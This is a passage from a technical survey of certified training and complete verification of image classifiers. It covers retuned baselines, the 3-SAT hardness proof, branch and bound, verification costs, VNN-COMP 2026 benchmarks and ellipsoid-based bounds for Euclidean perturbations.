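| CROWN-IBP, fused | 28.44% | 30.82% | 22.14% | 22.20% |
| SABR | 30.58% | 40.61% | 20.96% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 39.75% | 27.73% | 30.67% |

SABR gained 10 points of clean accuracy and nearly 8 points of certified accuracy. The two studies used different complete verifiers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gain. In CTBENCH, SABR looked little better than interval training on this dataset, but after retuning it was more than 7 points ahead. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search mostly raised clean accuracy and hardly improved certified accuracy.

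The search also reintroduced a decreasing weight on the ordinary loss, which Gowal and colleagues had used and later work had dropped. CTBENCH kept the loss weights fixed and used only the interval loss for plain interval training at 8/255. In the retuned network with the highest certified accuracy at that radius, the weight on the ordinary loss fell from 0.71 at the start of the warm-up to about 0.46 at the end. Training at a radius almost 1.5 times the test radius compensated for this remaining weight on the ordinary loss.

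A smaller search often finds most of the improvement. Kaulen and colleagues scored each search by the area under its best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 trials per seed increased this area by 0.6% to 6% in eleven of the twelve searches on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The exception was SABR on TinyImageNet, where it increased by 9%. Stopping at 50 trials would have halved the training computation but missed part of the largest improvement in the study.

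## Verifying the network after training

Measuring a trained network's certified accuracy requires running a verifier on every test image. Fast methods settle many images in a fraction of a second each. The rest go to an exact method, which can run for many minutes on one image without reaching an answer.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

An exact verifier has to decide whether any allowed change to an image makes a margin zero or negative. To show that this problem is NP-complete, Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a reduction from 3-SAT in the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. No known method does this quickly for every list.

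A small ReLU network can represent any such list. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let each input of the network range from 0 to 1. The clause above becomes the unit

$$\max(0,\; x_3 - x_1 - x_2),$$

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 for the other seven combinations of values. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses. With true-or-false inputs, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

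Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this, because setting every variable to 0.5 also makes the unit output 0. The network therefore needs a second output, which adds up the following expression over all variables:

$$\max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,2x-1)$$

This is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. The clauses have a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

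A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. Proving that none exists can be much harder, because the verifier may have to rule out an enormous number of cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark that uses this idea to test verifiers for bugs. The benchmark has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Each network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, for a maximum of 700 ReLUs. The correct answers are known in advance, which is rarely true of hard verification problems.

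Zhong and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a single ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so verifiers have to rely on computed bounds for that too.

### Bounding, splitting and bounding again

Branch and bound starts with the same linear bounds as an incomplete verifier and splits the problem only where they fail:

1. Compute lower bounds on all margins. If they are all positive, the image is certified.
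2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
3. Compute bounds for both cases. The chosen ReLU is linear in each of them, so it no longer needs an approximation.
4. Drop every case whose bounds are positive, and split the others again.

The procedure ends when no cases remain, when it finds a real counterexample or when time runs out.

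In the two-ReLU example from the discussion of multi-neuron relaxations, the inputs a and b lie between −1 and 1, the ReLUs receive z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b, and the margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The margin's true minimum is 0.5, but relaxing each ReLU separately gives a lower bound of −0.5.

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − a | −0.5 | Split the first ReLU |
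| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5a − 0.5b | −0.5 | Split the second ReLU |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − a − b | 0.5 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2a | 0.5 | Proved |

The proof takes five bound computations. Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but three final cases are enough because the margin is positive whenever the first ReLU is off.

The bounds in the table hold over the whole square of inputs, although each case covers only part of it. Using the condition that defines a case can make its bound much tighter. Suppose the margin were 1 + h₁. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, it equals 1 + a + b, whose minimum over the whole square is −1. That minimum is at a = b = −1, which is outside the case because z₁ is negative there. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, subtracts βz₁ from the bound, where β ≥ 0. This never raises the bound above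 the true minimum of the case, because z₁ is at least zero there. With β = 1, the bound becomes 1, which is exact.

No case needs a linear-program solver, and neither do the multipliers for joint constraints in MN-BaB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the underlying library can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a GPU.

For networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five, some verifiers can divide the range of an input instead. An image has thousands of pixel values, and halving the range of one usually changes little. NeuralSAT uses a technique from 3-SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

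### How quickly the cases multiply

If no case can be dropped, each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so twenty levels give about a million and thirty about a billion. A hypothetical GPU that bounds 10,000 cases per second would complete 22 levels in 1,000 seconds, and one ten times faster would complete only 25. Tighter bounds, such as those from multi-neuron constraints, can save more time than faster hardware, because dropping a case early also removes all the cases it would have been split into.

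Stable ReLUs never need splitting, so only the unstable ones add cases. Zhong and colleagues tested the reduction described earlier, which merges or deletes stable units, on twelve networks. The table shows how much five of them shrank on average. The program merges the stable active units into a few stable units, which remain in the reduced networks.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | ReLUs after reduction | Share left |
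|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 1,536 | 992 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Ordinary | 14,436 | 7,607 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adversarial | 62,464 | 6,495 | 10% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 3,251 | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | Adversarial and certified | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.5% |

The radius differs between networks, so training does not explain all of the variation. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only 9% of its units left to consider. But the largest network here has 187 times as many ReLUs as the smallest and only about seven times as many left to consider.

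The reduction took an average of 3.5 seconds or less for each network. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, it made α,β-CROWN 1.5 times faster on average. The speedup was 1.12 times for the first network in the table and 2.52 times for the last.

A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable, without changing what the network computes. The new version is therefore harder to verify only because of how it is built, and the organisers allow three times as long for it.

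MTL-IBP can leave thousands of unstable units in CNN-7, but verification is often still feasible because the verifier can drop most cases after a few splits, well before fixing every unit.

### From fast verifiers to slow ones

Research groups usually run several verifiers, from fastest to slowest. Mao and colleagues first try interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP, and run MN-BaB only on images that neither can certify. They limit verification to 1,000 seconds per image. Misclassified images need no proof because they cannot count towards certified accuracy.

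The next table shows how much each verifier adds for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The unstable shares are the lower and upper estimates explained earlier. An image is undecided if MN-BaB cannot certify it and no attack changes its label. The number of undecided images is calculated from the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

| Training method | Unstable ReLUs | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Undecided images |
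|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 11 |
| CROWN-IBP, fused | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 17 |
| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 135 |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 195 |
| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 188 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 328 |

Verifying with CROWN-IBP alone would rank the methods in nearly the opposite order to MN-BaB. The two networks trained on full bounds would have the highest certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP network's would be less than half as high. Training with MTL-IBP leaves more of the computation to verification.

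The same shift appears in the image counts. The interval-trained network classifies 6,749 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the fast verifiers certify all but about 1,290 of these. Most of the remaining images are vulnerable to an attack, and MN-BaB certifies only about 140 more. For SABR, MN-BaB certifies nearly 1,900 of the about 3,300 images that reach it, and for MTL-IBP, about 4,100 of about 5,550.

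The share of unstable units explains only part of this. STAPS leaves slightly fewer unstable units than SABR, yet interval bounds certify 0.72% of images for STAPS and 12.12% for SABR. Certification also depends on how much the error at each unstable unit affects the margins.

The choice of network depends on when the proofs are needed. A researcher who reports certified accuracy runs the verifier once and can wait a few days. A system that had to certify each new image as it arrived could not wait up to 1,000 seconds for an answer, so the interval-trained network might suit it better despite its lower accuracy.

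The choice of complete verifier matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, both certified the same 6,436 images, and only 15 others were certified by just one of them. Running both would have added very little certified accuracy and taken much longer.

### What the time limit means for the total

If all 10,000 images ran to the 1,000-second limit, verification would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. Networks trained only on attacks come close to this. For CNN-7 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks fail on 7,241 test images, which would take 84 days to verify if they all ran to the limit. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it would take 115 days. Mao and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images on any of the five benchmarks with either kind of adversarial training.

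Certified training reduces this to a few days or hours. In each row of the table, the training and certification times come from the same type of GPU.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Training, seconds | Certification, seconds | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 12,000 | 130,000 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 24,000 | 160,000 | 195 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | STAPS | 45,000 | 300,000 | 188 |
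| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 36,000 | 270,000 | 328 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 11,000 | 19,000 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 41,000 | 65,000 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | STAPS | 99,000 | 42,000 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 22,000 | 56,000 | 61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 67,000 | 4,900 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 110,000 | 18,000 | 20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | STAPS | 330,000 | 26,000 | 26 |
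| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 150,000 | 5,100 | 76 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certification took about 7 to 11 times as long as training. On TinyImageNet it took between a thirtieth and a sixth of the training time.

Undecided images account for most of the difference. Multiplying their number by 1,000 seconds gives a total within a factor of two of the published time for 24 of the 30 certified networks. At 8/255, for example, the estimates for the four methods above are 20,000, 77,000, 43,000 and 61,000 seconds. The verifiers' other work, including thousands of successful proofs, seems to take little time by comparison.

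Three of the published times differ from this estimate by a factor of more than ten. Interval training at 2/255 left 11 images undecided, which should take about 11,000 seconds, but the published time is 130,000 seconds. Fused CROWN-IBP at the same radius left 17 undecided, and its published time is 190,000 seconds. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, which left 76 images undecided, the published time is shorter than the estimate, at 5,100 seconds.

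A tenfold error in each of these three times would explain why they don't match the rest. Alternatively, MN-BaB may have taken a long time on images that it did eventually settle, or stopped early on some TinyImageNet images because it ran out of memory. But the three figures are weak evidence, and the interval-trained network may take about as long to verify as to train, instead of eleven times as long.

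The contrast between the datasets does not depend on these figures. Even if MTL-IBP took 51,000 seconds to verify on TinyImageNet, that would be a third of its training time. Training takes longer on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because it has twice as many training images, each with four times as many pixels. The verifier also has fewer images to check, since it can skip those the network misclassifies, and MTL-IBP classifies only 36% of the test images correctly, compared with 79% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

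If the undecided images take most of the time, halving the 1,000-second limit should nearly halve the total. The only certifications lost would be for images that MN-BaB certifies between 500 and 1,000 seconds. Mao and colleagues do not report how many there are.

### Better training has left more images undecided

The 2026 competition added a benchmark of networks trained with the CTRAIN library, called Challenging Certified Training. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

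| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

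Verification timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. At 1,000 seconds each, these images alone would take nearly 35 days on one machine, and the wide network at 2/255 accounts for almost 17 of those days.

The CNN-7 in the first row has a higher certified accuracy than any network in the 2025 comparison by Mao and colleagues. It also has twice as many undecided images as their MTL-IBP network, although the two studies used different verifiers.

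At 2/255, the verifier may limit the wide network's certified accuracy more than the training does. If every undecided image were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the ordinary CNN-7. The wide network could therefore be more robust than the CNN-7, even though its proven accuracy is nearly 6 points lower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for progress in this field.

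At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the verifier timed out on fewer than 1.5% of images. A better verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by little more than a percentage point, and any larger gain has to come from training.

### Larger networks and the verification competition

The competition compares verifiers on many kinds of network, under the same limits and on cloud machines that cost the same. Most teams in 2026 chose a machine with an Nvidia A10G, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in total.

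Organisers limit the time for each problem, and most benchmarks may take at most six hours in total. For the two rows below marked as averages, the limit is the total time divided by the number of problems.

| Benchmark | Training | Parameters | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Ordinary | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, one with a weak interval loss | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
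| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | With CROWN bounds | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |
| Challenging Certified Training | Certified | not listed | 360 seconds (average) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Ordinary | 138 million | 1,200 seconds (average) |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are hard to bound because of their other nonlinear operations, so the vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their problems use ε = 1/255.

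Competition problems are also harder than a random sample of images. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. About 18% of the remaining problems have a counterexample, and the proposers kept these to expose verifiers that wrongly certify them. A verifier's success rate on such a benchmark is therefore not the network's certified accuracy.

α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques, including optimised slopes, mixed integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and gives up if none of them settles the problem. It finished ninth, ahead of four more elaborate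 tools, though several of these entered fewer benchmarks.

### Tighter bounds for Euclidean changes

Some recent verifiers save time by tightening the bounds before any splitting. The gains are clearest for perturbations whose Euclidean length must stay below a radius ρ, which makes the allowed region a ball instead of a box.

Ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds for a ball because it encloses each layer's values in a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, that factor is about 55.

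SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This works well for networks trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast the outputs can change. In other networks, the region of values the neurons can actually take is often long, thin and tilted. If two neurons nearly always rise together, an ellipsoid of this kind around their values also contains points where one is high and the other low.

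In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted region by recording it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights. Using it exactly would require checking that a large, dense matrix has no negative eigenvalues, for every layer and at every optimisation step. They replace this check with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry with a weighted sum of the other entries in its row. The condition takes far less computation to check, and for a convolution most of those other entries are zero. During branch and bound, the program computes the most computationally intensive term once per image and reuses it for every case.

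The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image for four networks, with a limit of 150 seconds for methods that use branch and bound. The attack column gives an upper limit on the verified accuracy any verifier could reach.

| Network and ρ | Training | Attack | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | Lipschitz-regularised | 72.5% | 6% (139 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
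| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, 8/255 | Ordinary | 75.5% | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 32/255 | Adversarial | 63.5% | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small, 0.25 | Adversarial | 98.5% | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |

On all four networks, the new bounds without branch and bound certified far more images than β-CROWN with branch and bound, and took less time. Adding branch and bound to the new bounds raised verified accuracy by another 4 to 10 points. Training still matters, because the best method came within 2 points of the upper limit on the regularised CIFAR-10 network but remained about 14 points below it on the other two.

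Additional constraints and cuts helped much less. BICCOS, which derives extra constraints from the cases that branch and bound has already closed, certified at most 1.5 points more than β-CROWN on any network tested. Chiu and colleagues group it broadly with Clip-and-Verify (2025), which uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the region the verifier must still check. They note that such methods tighten verification considerably at small radii but usually help less as the radius grows, because the number of unstable units rises quickly.

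These results do not apply directly to the networks in CTBENCH. Letting every pixel value change by up to 8/255 allows perturbations up to 55 times as long as a Euclidean radius of 8/255 does. The affine-image method extends to per-pixel changes in theory, but Chiu and colleagues tested it only on changes limited by Euclidean length.
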